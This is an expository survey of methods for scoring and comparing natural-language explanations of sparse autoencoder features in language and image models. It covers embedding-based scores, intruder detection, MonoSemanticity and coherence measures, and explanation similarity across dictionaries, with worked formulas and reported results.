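### Agreement with other scores and with people

To measure how closely the five scores agree, Paulo and colleagues applied them all to the same 800 explanations. The features came from four layers of the dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, and each had 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the explanations. The last column comes from a separate study with human raters.

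| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.73 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing agrees well with simulation, and embedding with surprisal, but the two pairs agree much less with each other. Fuzzing and simulation test whether an explanation identifies the right tokens, whereas embedding and surprisal give one number for a whole text. Detection also concerns whole texts, but its scorer can look for a particular word, which may be why it agrees fairly well with both pairs. On a smaller set of 100 features, using a better simulator (Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Llama 3.1 70B) raised the correlation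 between simulation and embedding only from 0.14 to 0.21.

In the human study, raters saw an explanation next to a text and judged whether the explanation was unrelated to the text, was vaguely related to it, was incomplete but present in it, or described the activation of the tokens. Each explanation's rating was the average over at least five texts. The study covered 81 explanations and 700 texts.

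The highest rating on the scale was for explanations that describe the tokens, so the scale favours scores that work at the token level. Raters who had sorted texts into activating and non-activating ones might have agreed more with the embedding score. The sample is also small, at 81 explanations. At that size, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5, and a correlation of 0.69 has one of roughly 0.55 to 0.8. Fuzzing's lead over the embedding score is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the tiny difference between the embedding and surprisal scores could well be.

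### Topics and tokens

Embedding scores agree poorly with simulation scores because an embedding model compresses a whole text into one vector, which mostly reflects what the text is about. The vector carries little information about a single word among thirty, and the model's input doesn't mark the word on which the feature is active.

One feature that Paulo and colleagues examined is active on the word "plus". Its wordy explanation describes logical operators and conjunctions, including ones that add or contrast information. In several texts, the simulation scorer used this explanation to predict an activation on "plus" and nowhere else, and the simulation score was 0.73. The embedding score was 0.43, slightly worse than chance. The activating texts were about topics unrelated to logic or grammar, such as installation costs, home-made potato bread and an interview about Wonder Woman, so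 there was no reason to expect their embeddings to be close to the explanation's.

For another feature the result was the opposite, with 0.74 for embedding and 0.04 for simulation. Its explanation describes verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement or progression. Most of the activating texts mention motion, which the embedding model detected. But the explanation doesn't identify the right tokens. In one text the feature is active in the phrase "to close down", while the simulation scorer predicted activations on "waited" and on a later "to".

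Judging by these two cases, a dictionary with many grammatical features would probably have a lower average embedding score than one with many topical features, even if its explanations were just as accurate. Paulo and colleagues recommend embedding scores for quick iteration and for roughly separating good explanations from bad ones. Even for rough separation, a cutoff of 0.5 would discard the explanation of "plus".

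Insensitivity to detail can be an advantage when the scorer is unreliable. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison of explainers, human experts scored far below the standard pipeline on detection but almost level with it on embedding. The qualifications in the experts' explanations seem to have confused the language model, and perhaps they didn't confuse the embedding model. But the embedding model may instead have missed the differences between the explanations, and we can't tell which happened from the scores alone.

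Embedding scores sometimes barely differ from chance. In a small test in 2026, a researcher took 40 random features from a dictionary of about 262,000 for the model Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote three explanations of each feature, one based on the five strongest activating texts and two based on the output of a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this tool, which describes a model's activations in words. The test used the average gap in cosine similarity instead of the AUROC, and activating texts were only about 0.01 to 0.02 closer to the explanation than non-activating ones. For about 40% of the explanations, the non-activating texts were closer on average.

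A gap of 0.01 is hard to interpret on its own, because some embedding models spread texts out more than others. The 40% is more informative, since explanations with no relation to their features would have a negative gap about half the time. Detection and fuzzing scores were near chance too, so embeddings weren't the only problem.

The researcher later judged the split between explanation texts and test texts inadequate. The explanations written from activating texts were based on the five strongest ones, and the test used the next ten. For one feature, the three strongest texts were about Redbubble, a website that sells printed goods on demand, and one explanation mentioned this. Texts further down the list included a note about a software fix and an article about an Indian bandit, which no explainer could have anticipated from the first few texts. The poor scores could therefore be due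 to the split or to the features themselves, so they are weak evidence against any scoring method.

### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose avoid such problems by not using explanations. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell its activating texts from other texts, even if the person can't put the difference into words. They test this with intruder detection, which they adapted from a 2009 test of topic models in which people looked for the word that didn't belong in a list.

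The evaluator, a person or a language model, sees five texts of 32 tokens each and has to pick the intruder, the one text that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other features. The active tokens are marked in the four activating texts, and about the same number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. The feature's score is the share of correct answers, which would average 20% with random guessing.

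Paulo and Belrose did the human version themselves, on 105 features from four SAEs for the small model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time, or 78% when the activating texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as the humans did (Spearman correlation 0.83). The small model Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so the evaluator has to be fairly capable.

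The correlation of 0.83 is higher than any correlation between an explanation score and the human ratings in the earlier study, but the two studies aren't comparable, because in intruder detection the human and the language model do the same task. Their agreement shows that the model can replace the human in that task, but not whether the task measures interpretability. The human scores are also noisy, because each is based on only 10 to 20 answers. For a feature with a true accuracy of 64%, the typical error with 15 answers is about 12 percentage points.

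Intruder detection does deal with one weakness of explanation scores. An explanation can score well by listing several unrelated meanings, as with the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In intruder detection, if a feature's four texts were on four different subjects, the intruder would be hard to find, so a polysemantic feature should get a low score.

However, the marks could weaken the test. They fall on random tokens in the intruder and on meaningful tokens in the other texts, so an evaluator might sometimes recognise the intruder by its oddly placed marks without seeing what the other texts share.

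Paulo and Belrose also used the task to study whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. Here all five texts activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. If a feature simply indicated that one concept is present, the texts would all look alike and accuracy would stay near 20%. With four strongly activating texts and one weakly activating text, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. With four weak ones and one strong one, it did so about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strongly activating text looked the most typical of the five, while the weak ones differed among themselves. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't both have a single meaning and be simply on or off. An average over all activation strengths therefore combines strong activations that are fairly easy to interpret with weak ones that are harder.

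### Comparing activating texts with each other

Intruder detection needs a capable language model, so Paulo and Belrose also developed a cheaper alternative called example-embedding scoring. It resembles an embedding score, except that activating texts take the place of the explanation. For a text with embedding $\mathbf{q}$, let

$$d(\mathbf{q})=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}^{+}_i)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}^{-}_i)\Big),$$

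where $\mathbf{e}^{+}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}^{+}_N$ are the embeddings of other activating texts and $\mathbf{e}^{-}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}^{-}_N$ are those of non-activating texts. If activating texts resemble each other, $d$ should be larger when $\mathbf{q}$ is an activating text than when it is a non-activating one, and an AUROC measures how often this is so.

The method worked poorly at first. In a 2025 preprint of the same study, the embedding model had only 22 million parameters, and its scores correlated at 0.48 with human intruder accuracy on 56 features. Paulo and Belrose wrote that the main weakness was the method's low sensitivity to the active token. They marked the active tokens in each text, but ordinary embedding models are not trained to interpret such marks.

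The version published in 2026 uses a 400-million-parameter embedding model trained on the task. The training texts came from about 300 features of another small model, Pythia-160M, and training increased the similarity between the embeddings of texts that activate the same feature. The table gives each score's Pearson correlation with human intruder accuracy on just over 100 features.

| Score | Uses an explanation | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
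|---|---|---|
| Example embedding, after training | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |
| Example embedding, before training | No | 0.42 |

Training nearly doubled the correlation with human accuracy. It also raised the correlation with fuzzing, which depends on marked tokens, from 0.50 to 0.87, and lowered the correlation with detection, which depends on whole texts, from 0.60 to 0.52. This is good evidence that the model's insensitivity to marked tokens was the problem and that training can largely fix it.

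The training still depends on explanations. Paulo and Belrose trained only on features that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so the embedding model learned similarity from features that a language model had already explained well. The features in the human comparison came from a different model, so the embedding model can't simply have memorised them. But it may still be poor at recognising features that are coherent but hard to describe, which are part of the reason Paulo and Belrose wanted to leave out explanations.

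The table also gives mixed support for scoring without explanations. Fuzzing depends on an explainer and a scorer, yet it agrees with human intruder accuracy as closely as the methods that use no explanation. On these features, explanations apparently added little noise to fuzzing scores. The clearer advantages of leaving them out are that scoring involves fewer arbitrary choices and, with embeddings, takes little compute.

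### Similarity weighted by activation

A simpler measure asks only how similar the activating examples are to each other and doesn't compare them with non-activating ones. Trifonov and colleagues did this for sentences in 2018, and newer versions do it for images. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, call their version clarity. It is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of a unit's most activating images. There is a shortcut that avoids comparing every pair. If each of $n$ embeddings is first scaled to length 1, and $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ is their mean, then

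$$\text{clarity}=\frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\lVert\bar{\mathbf{v}}\rVert^2-\frac{1}{n}\Big).$$

If the embeddings all point the same way, their mean has length 1 and clarity is 1. If they point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out and clarity is close to 0.

Low clarity can mean that a unit has several distinct meanings or none at all. Dreyer and colleagues therefore measure polysemanticity separately. An algorithm sorts the images into two groups, and the score is 1 minus the similarity between the groups' combined embeddings, so it is high if those embeddings point in different directions.

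Clarity depends on how many top images the researcher includes. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, include all the images and weight each pair by activation instead. Let $\tilde a_n$ be a feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. The MonoSemanticity score is the weighted average

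$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}.$$

For example, suppose three images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The two strongest images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the weak one has similarities of 0.2 and 0.1 to them, respectively. The weights of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is 0.748/0.98, or 0.76. The weak image has little effect on it. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which would give 0.25 here. Under that formula, a feature active on few images would always score close to 0, but the paper reports scores as high as 1.00, so Pach and colleagues almost certainly computed the weighted average.

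They checked the score against people's judgements. In each of 1,000 questions, three people saw the 16 images that most activated each of two units and chose the set whose images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score about four times in five. Agreement was 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, 85% for differences of 0.4 to 0.5, and 96% for differences of 0.7 to 0.8.

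This shows that the embedding model's similarity scores for images largely match people's judgments. It is weaker evidence about the meaning of features, since people saw only the top 16 images and were asked about similarity. The results also support large differences in score better than small ones. For the last layer of the image model CLIP, the average score was about 0.01 for neurons and 0.23 for the features of an SAE with four times as many units. Another SAE design of the same size averaged 0.19. People can barely see a difference of 0.04 between two units, although an average over thousands of units can be precise enough to establish a difference that small.

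The choice of summary statistic also matters. Pach and colleagues' main comparison uses the highest score in each dictionary, which tends to rise with dictionary size because there are more features to choose from. For one SAE design on CLIP's last layer, the highest score rose from 0.82 with as many features as neurons to 1.00 with 64 times as many. The average score rose from 0.16 to 0.23 with four times as many features as neurons, then fell to 0.13 with 64 times as many. A feature that is active on only two nearly identical images would score close to 1, so a perfect score in a very large dictionary is not impressive.

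### What the embedding model contributes

The scores also depend heavily on the embedding model. Pach and colleagues mostly used DINOv2, a model trained only on images. With DINOv2, neurons averaged 0.01 and features averaged 0.23. With a version of CLIP, the same neurons averaged 0.48 and the same features 0.62. Features scored higher than neurons with both models, but a score of 0.48, which would be excellent with DINOv2, is almost no evidence of interpretability with CLIP.

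Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, attribute such differences to anisotropy, where a model's embeddings crowd together in one region. Two random images then have similar embeddings whatever they show. In their tests, the average similarity between images was 0.07 for DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2), 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. MonoSemanticity scores were also lowest for DINOv3 and highest for CLIP.

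AUROC-based scores are less exposed to this problem. If an embedding model raises all similarities by the same amount, the ranking of activating and non-activating texts doesn't change, but an average similarity rises by the full amount. Subtracting the average similarity of random pairs could correct for this. Neurons can approximate that baseline because they are active to some degree on nearly every image. After subtracting the neurons' score, the features score 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.14 with CLIP, which are much closer together than the unadjusted scores of 0.23 and 0.62.

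This kind of correction would not help with tokens. Pach and colleagues leave the adaptation to text for future work, and note that an image can activate a feature on its own, whereas a word needs its context. If researchers embed whole texts, the measure would have the same trouble with "plus" as an embedding score. The researcher who tested the 40 Gemma features has proposed a still untested alternative, which is to embed only a few tokens just before or after the strongest activation. High similarity among the earlier tokens would suggest that the feature responds to its input, and high similarity among the later ones would suggest that it relates to what comes next.

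### Coherence without an embedding model

Filus and Pokuciński remove the embedding model altogether and use the dictionary to judge similarity. They describe each image by the set of features that are active on it, where a feature counts as active if it exceeds its own average activation in the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of features they share divided by the number active on at least one of them:

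$$J(B_n,B_m)=\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|}.$$

Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky Monosemanticity Score measures latent activation coherence, or how consistently the same other features are active alongside a given one. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it, with at most 1,000 pairs chosen at random. If one image activates features for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates features for wings, beaks, feathers and branches, they share three of the five features, so their similarity is 0.6. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose theory of similarity compares things by their shared and distinctive features.

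Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of three image models and compared the new score with the MonoSemanticity score, feature by feature. For DINOv3, the Spearman correlation was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. For CLIP, whose embeddings are the most crowded, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. We would expect this if crowding distorts the MonoSemanticity score, but it doesn't show which score is right when they disagree.

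A second experiment compared both scores with something more independent. Filus and Pokuciński trained a simple classifier to recognise 100 kinds of object from an SAE's features, then deleted the features that mattered most for one kind and measured how far accuracy on it fell. Deleting a few features should do more damage if each feature stands for one clear concept. Across the 18 SAEs for each model, the correlations between the average score and the damage were:

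| Image model | Features deleted | Coherence score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DINOv3 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| BLIP2 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The coherence score does better for CLIP, and the MonoSemanticity score does better for the other two models. Sparsity may partly explain both sets of correlations. Some of the SAEs allowed only 10 active features per image, and others allowed up to 64. When the classifier has fewer active features to rely on, each deletion is likely to harm it more, whether or not the features have clear meanings. The SAEs with 10 active features also tended to have higher coherence scores.

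Using the dictionary to score itself has another drawback. Near-copies of the same feature are active together and make images look more alike, which raises the score without making any feature clearer. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for this by measuring how much the original model's embeddings vary among the images that activate a feature, but that requires embeddings again.

The score also assumes that a clear concept appears in similar surroundings, as wings appear with beaks and feathers. This is often true of objects in photographs, and Filus and Pokuciński tested only image models. The assumption would often fail in text. For example, the word "plus" appears in sentences about building costs, bread and comic books. These sentences probably activate few of the same features, so a feature for "plus" would get a low coherence score even though it has one clear meaning.

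## Comparing explanations with one another by embedding distance

Researchers also compare explanations with each other using explanation similarity, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two explanations. It uses no test texts or predictions, so it can show whether two explanations are worded as if they were about the same thing, but not whether either is right. Researchers have used it to compare whole dictionaries, to judge whether a feature has several meanings, and to check that different features get different explanations.

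### Matching two dictionaries

The features of an SAE come in an arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 500 in another. Comparing two dictionaries therefore starts with pairing their features, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.7 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. Pairing A1 with its nearest neighbour, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.5.

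In the first version of their study, from 2024, Paulo and colleagues matched features by their decoder vectors and then compared the explanations of each pair. They embedded the explanations and put the embeddings into two matrices, $E$ and $F$, with one row per feature and matched features in the same row. The Frobenius inner product multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. If every embedding has length 1, this is the sum of the explanation similarities:

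$$\langle E,F\rangle_F=\sum_i\sum_j E_{ij}F_{ij}=\sum_i\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{f}_i).$$

Dividing by the number of features gives the average.

SAEs from nearby layers of the residual stream were highly similar by this measure. The residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs, so neighbouring layers hold much of the same information. SAEs for the MLPs, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, overlapped less from layer to layer. This is plausible, since an MLP's output is only what one layer adds to the total. The version of the study that Paulo and colleagues published in 2025 no longer includes the similarity claim in its abstract, and its main results are about scoring methods and ways of writing explanations.

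Part of the overlap may also come from a shared random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started training from the same seed, and mentions this as a problem for another study that matched features across layers. Paulo and colleagues also used Gemma Scope, so neighbouring layers may have looked more alike than they would with different seeds.

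The random seed strongly affects which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same activations of the small model Pythia-160M, in the same order, and changed only the seed. They matched features between the SAEs once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. In SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

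The Hungarian algorithm also pairs the features that have no true counterpart, however poor the fit, so the average explanation similarity includes these forced pairs. If the shared 42% of features had a similarity of 0.9 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.67. Two dictionaries whose features all correspond loosely could have the same average.

### Whether matched features get similar explanations

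In *Position*, which argues that SAEs should find the same features every time, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether features with similar vectors have similar explanations. They paired the features of two SAEs, also for Pythia-160M and with 16,384 features each, and sorted the pairs into five groups by the similarity of their decoder vectors. GPT-4.1 explained each feature from the ten texts that activated it most strongly. GPT-4.1, rather than an embedding model, then rated the similarity of the two explanations in a pair from 1 to 10. Each average rating in the table comes from 20 pairs.

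| Decoder similarity | Pairs in the group | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The trend is clear, but the top group spans a wide range of decoder similarities and contains 83% of the pairs, so the ratings don't show whether a pair with a similarity of 0.6 is as close in meaning as one with 0.95. Using one model as both explainer and judge may also have strengthened the trend, because a judge can easily recognise its own style of description.

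A language model has one clear advantage over an embedding model here because it can ignore wording that every explanation shares. Nearly all the explanations in Song and colleagues' printed sample begin with "Activates on", and this shared opening would probably make the embeddings of every pair more alike. GPT-4.1 still gave only 2 out of 10 to a pair in which one feature was supposed to respond to LaTeX mathematics and the other to the start of code blocks in Go and Rust.

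Comparing every explanation in one dictionary with every explanation in another takes far less work with embeddings than with a judge. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features each give about 268 million possible pairs. A judge would have to rate every pair, whereas an embedding model needs to process only the 32,768 explanations.

### Following a feature from layer to layer

In an older study, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), Balcells, Lerner and colleagues linked features across the twelve layers of GPT-2 small by their activations instead of their vectors. Their measures included the Pearson correlation between two features' activations over 10 million tokens, and Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They had also tried the similarity of decoder vectors, but early results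 were not promising, which is a reason to be cautious about any comparison of layers that depends on it.

The explanations came from GPT-3.5 by way of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their explanations. Balcells and colleagues printed random samples of pairs at different levels of similarity, so readers can see how well the explanations keep up with the activations. Some of them, shortened:

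| Similarity of activations | Feature in one layer | Feature in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson 0.00 | names of people or characters | jars or containers |
| Pearson 0.43 | source credits | news sources |
| Pearson 0.71 | the surname "Mul" | the city of Varanasi |
| Pearson 0.82 | long number sequences | phone numbers |
| Pearson 0.98 | people's names | the name "Don" |
| Jaccard 0.21 | phrases about including everyone | inclusivity and unity |
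| Jaccard 0.49 | seriousness or urgency | seriousness and urgency |

Features with more similar activations generally have closer explanations, but there are exceptions in both directions. The two features for seriousness and urgency have almost the same explanation, yet they are active together on fewer than half of the tokens where either is active. Another feature has nearly the same activations across six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between consecutive layers, but its explanations vary and include the word "panic", intense fear or alarm, and a sense of urgency or crisis. Someone reading only the explanations might think that the feature's meaning had drifted.

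Balcells and colleagues treated a feature as passing through to the next layer if its correlation with a feature there was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by showing a person random pairs of features with their explanations and asking whether the two features seemed equivalent. Because the explanations helped set the threshold, agreement between the explanations of pairs above it is not independent evidence that the features are the same.

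In several exceptions, a pair of features had a correlation above 0.99 but quite different explanations, because one of the explanations was wrong. GPT-3.5 had described one feature as responding to padding or cushioning, when it responds to the words "pad" and "pads". It had described another as a geographical location, when it responds to the letters "ria". Balcells and colleagues suggest looking for such disagreements to catch bad explanations. This is a sounder use of explanation similarity than most, because the activations already show that the features are alike.

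### One feature with several meanings

Explanation similarity can also be applied within a single feature. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each feature five descriptions instead of one. Their method takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, embeds them, and sorts them into five clusters of similar texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating texts. If $\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_k$ are the embeddings of the $k$ descriptions, the score is the average similarity over all pairs:

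$$P=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j).$$

Five descriptions give ten pairs. Kopf and colleagues call $P$ the polysemanticity score, although a high value means the feature seems to have a single meaning.

The number of clusters is fixed at five, so the score depends on how a feature's meanings are spread over them. Suppose descriptions of the same meaning have a similarity of 0.9 and descriptions of different meanings have a similarity of 0.4. A feature with one meaning scores 0.9. A feature with two meanings scores 0.7 if one meaning takes up four clusters, but 0.6 if they split three to two. The score therefore doesn't measure how many meanings a feature has, and it is high for a feature with a rare second meaning that never gets its own cluster.

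The method can also find several meanings where there is only one. For the feature that responds to "plus", the clusters might follow the topics of the texts, and if the descriptions mention those topics, the score will be low. A preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives some reason to expect this, because it reports that the language model tended to describe an obvious concept together with its context, while a human annotator often named the concept alone.

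Kopf and colleagues checked the score by giving features randomly chosen descriptions. The similarities were notably lower than for the real descriptions, so the score carries some information about the feature. They also asked seven people to describe the clusters of eight features and rate, from 0 to 1, how well their own labels fitted together. They report strong agreement overall. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the human rating was 0.40 and the score was 0.38. The sample of eight features is small, however, and because people worked from the same five clusters, the study can't show whether the clusters divided the texts sensibly.

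A more serious problem is that descriptions can agree with each other without being accurate. Of the models Kopf and colleagues tested, Gemma Scope's SAE features had the highest scores in every layer, which suggests that they have the clearest single meanings. Kopf and colleagues also had a language model write ten texts from each description, and used AUROC to measure whether the feature was more active on these than on 1,000 random texts. The average AUROC over all five descriptions was 0.65 for GPT-2 XL neurons but 0.43 for Gemma Scope features, which is worse than chance.

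Part of this may be an artefact, because the printed formula gives no credit for ties, and SAE features are often inactive on both kinds of text. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since Neuronpedia's explanations scored 0.62 on the same test for Gemma Scope features. The five descriptions agreed most closely with each other on the features they described least well.

### Whether unlike features get unlike explanations

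Features that have little in common shouldn't have nearly identical explanations. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into two measures. Its explainer is a language model that writes an explanation directly from a feature's decoder vector. In training, it writes six candidate explanations for each feature, and another model writes four texts from each candidate. The explainer then learns to prefer the candidate whose texts activate the feature most strongly.

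To compare explainers, He and colleagues took 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B that they had not used in training, which gives about two million pairs. For each pair, they calculated the similarity between the decoder vectors and the similarity between the embedded explanations. They counted the 10% of pairs with the lowest decoder similarity, about 200,000, as distant.

The Feature Semantic Similarity Rate (FSSR) is the share of distant pairs whose explanation similarity is in the top tenth of all pairs. In symbols, with $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of distant pairs, $s_{ij}$ for the explanation similarity of features $i$ and $j$, and $q_{90}$ for the value that 90% of all pairs fall below,

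$$\mathrm{FSSR}=\frac{\big|\{(i,j)\in\mathcal{D}: s_{ij}\ge q_{90}\}\big|}{|\mathcal{D}|}.$$

Distant Text Similarity is simply the average of $s_{ij}$ over the distant pairs. Lower is better for both.

| Explanations | FSSR | Distant Text Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o-mini) | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

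About three quarters of the improvement on each measure comes from replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude, without any special training.

If explanation similarity were unrelated to decoder similarity, 10% of the distant pairs would land in the top tenth for explanation similarity. The default explanations have an FSSR of 15.92%, which is worse than chance. One possible reason is that the distant pairs aren't very distant. The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and random directions in that many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarities center on 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/64, or 0.016, so the lowest tenth would fall below about −0.02. If the decoder vectors behaved similarly, many distant pairs would be barely less similar than a typical pair. Some features with clearly negative similarity could even be related, such as two competing readings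 of the same word.

FSSR is also less easily distorted than Distant Text Similarity. Its threshold $q_{90}$ comes from the same explainer's explanations, so a stock phrase that raised every similarity by the same amount would leave FSSR unchanged but raise Distant Text Similarity by that amount. Adding an arbitrary detail to each explanation, true or not, would lower Distant Text Similarity. It would also make explanation similarity more random and push FSSR towards 10%, which could explain part of the fall from 15.92% but not a value as low as 3.74%.

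The examples from He and colleagues show how much embedding distance depends on wording. For two distant features, the default explanations were technical terms related to web development and technical terms related to databases. SAEExplainer described the first as HTML and CSS elements and the second as database code that uses the Laravel framework. These explanations are more distinct and may well be more accurate. On the same layer of the model, texts written from SAEExplainer's explanations activated the feature at more than half of its recorded maximum 58% of the time, compared with 34% for the default explanations.

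Texts written from Claude's explanations succeeded 56% of the time, almost as often as those written from SAEExplainer's, although Claude's FSSR was nearly twice as high. Something other than accuracy probably contributes to this gap in FSSR. SAEExplainer takes the decoder vector as input, so it will tend to write different explanations for different vectors, even when both explanations are wrong. Claude works from texts instead. SAEExplainer's training also favours narrow explanations, as scoring by written texts generally does.

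### From similar explanations to similar features

Song and colleagues found that features with similar vectors usually have similar explanations. Similar explanations are much weaker evidence that two features are alike, because there are so many unrelated pairs. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features each form 268 million possible pairs, of which at most 16,384 can be one-to-one matches. If only one unrelated pair in a thousand had nearly identical explanations, there would be about 268,000 such pairs, or 16 for every match. There would be even more if an explainer gave many features identical explanations. These false matches are a good reason to match features by vectors or activations first and look at explanations afterwards.

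Two matched features can differ even when their explanations are nearly identical. In Song and colleagues' sample, GPT-4.1 gave 9 out of 10 to two features that both respond to "yellow", one described as mentions of the colour and the other as the word itself. Their decoder similarity was between 0.34 and 0.58, too low to count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule. Each feature may cover only some uses of the word, or the explanations may omit what distinguishes them.

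Wrong explanations can also have similar embeddings. Paulo and Belrose print the explanations of two features from the same SAE. One explanation is about punctuation marks, and the other is about punctuation marks or short words between clauses. Their detection scores were 0.49 and 0.46, no better than guessing. An embedding model would put these explanations close together, but the most likely thing the features have in common is that the explainer found no pattern in either. Paulo and Belrose picked low-scoring explanations for this part of their sample, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are. Similar explanations can also get different scores, even when they explain the same feature.

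Embedding distance can also miss differences in meaning that depend on small words or word order. Embedding models represent the subject of a text much better than its logic, and a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words. "The word *stop* after *don't*" and "the word *stop*, except after *don't*" would probably have very similar embeddings, although no token fits both. So would "a number before a unit" and "a unit before a number". Many explanations are too simple for this to matter. It matters most for careful explanations that state exceptions and boundaries, like those that the human experts wrote for Parkhamchuk and Payne.

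Embedding distance could also place two explanations too far apart when they describe the same thing. One of Song and colleagues' matched features responds to function definitions in code, between the list of parameters and the body. The explanation of its partner is about the opening brace of a function body. Both describe the same place in a program, and GPT-4.1 gave the pair 9 out of 10. An embedding model would capture that both are about code, but might not place them much closer together than the explanations of two unrelated programming features.

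### Subtracting a baseline from shuffled pairs

A raw similarity of 0.8 between two explanations is hard to interpret unless we know how similar unrelated explanations are. Filus and Pokuciński found that, for images, this baseline depends heavily on the embedding model, and there is no reason to expect it to depend less on the model for explanations. A simple way to estimate the baseline is to shuffle the pairs and measure the similarity again.

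Take two invented dictionaries with three features each. The table shows the explanation similarity of every pair, with the matched pairs on the diagonal.

| | B1: events expected later | B2: the colour yellow | B3: opening braces in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: future events | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| A2: the word "yellow" | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| A3: mathematical symbols | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

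The similarities of the matched pairs sum to 2.40 (the Frobenius inner product) and average 0.80. The six other pairs average 0.50, so matching adds 0.30. Most of the 0.80 comes from the embedding model and the general style of the explanations. The third pair looks moderately similar at 0.62 but is only 0.12 above the 0.50 baseline, as we would expect of a forced match.

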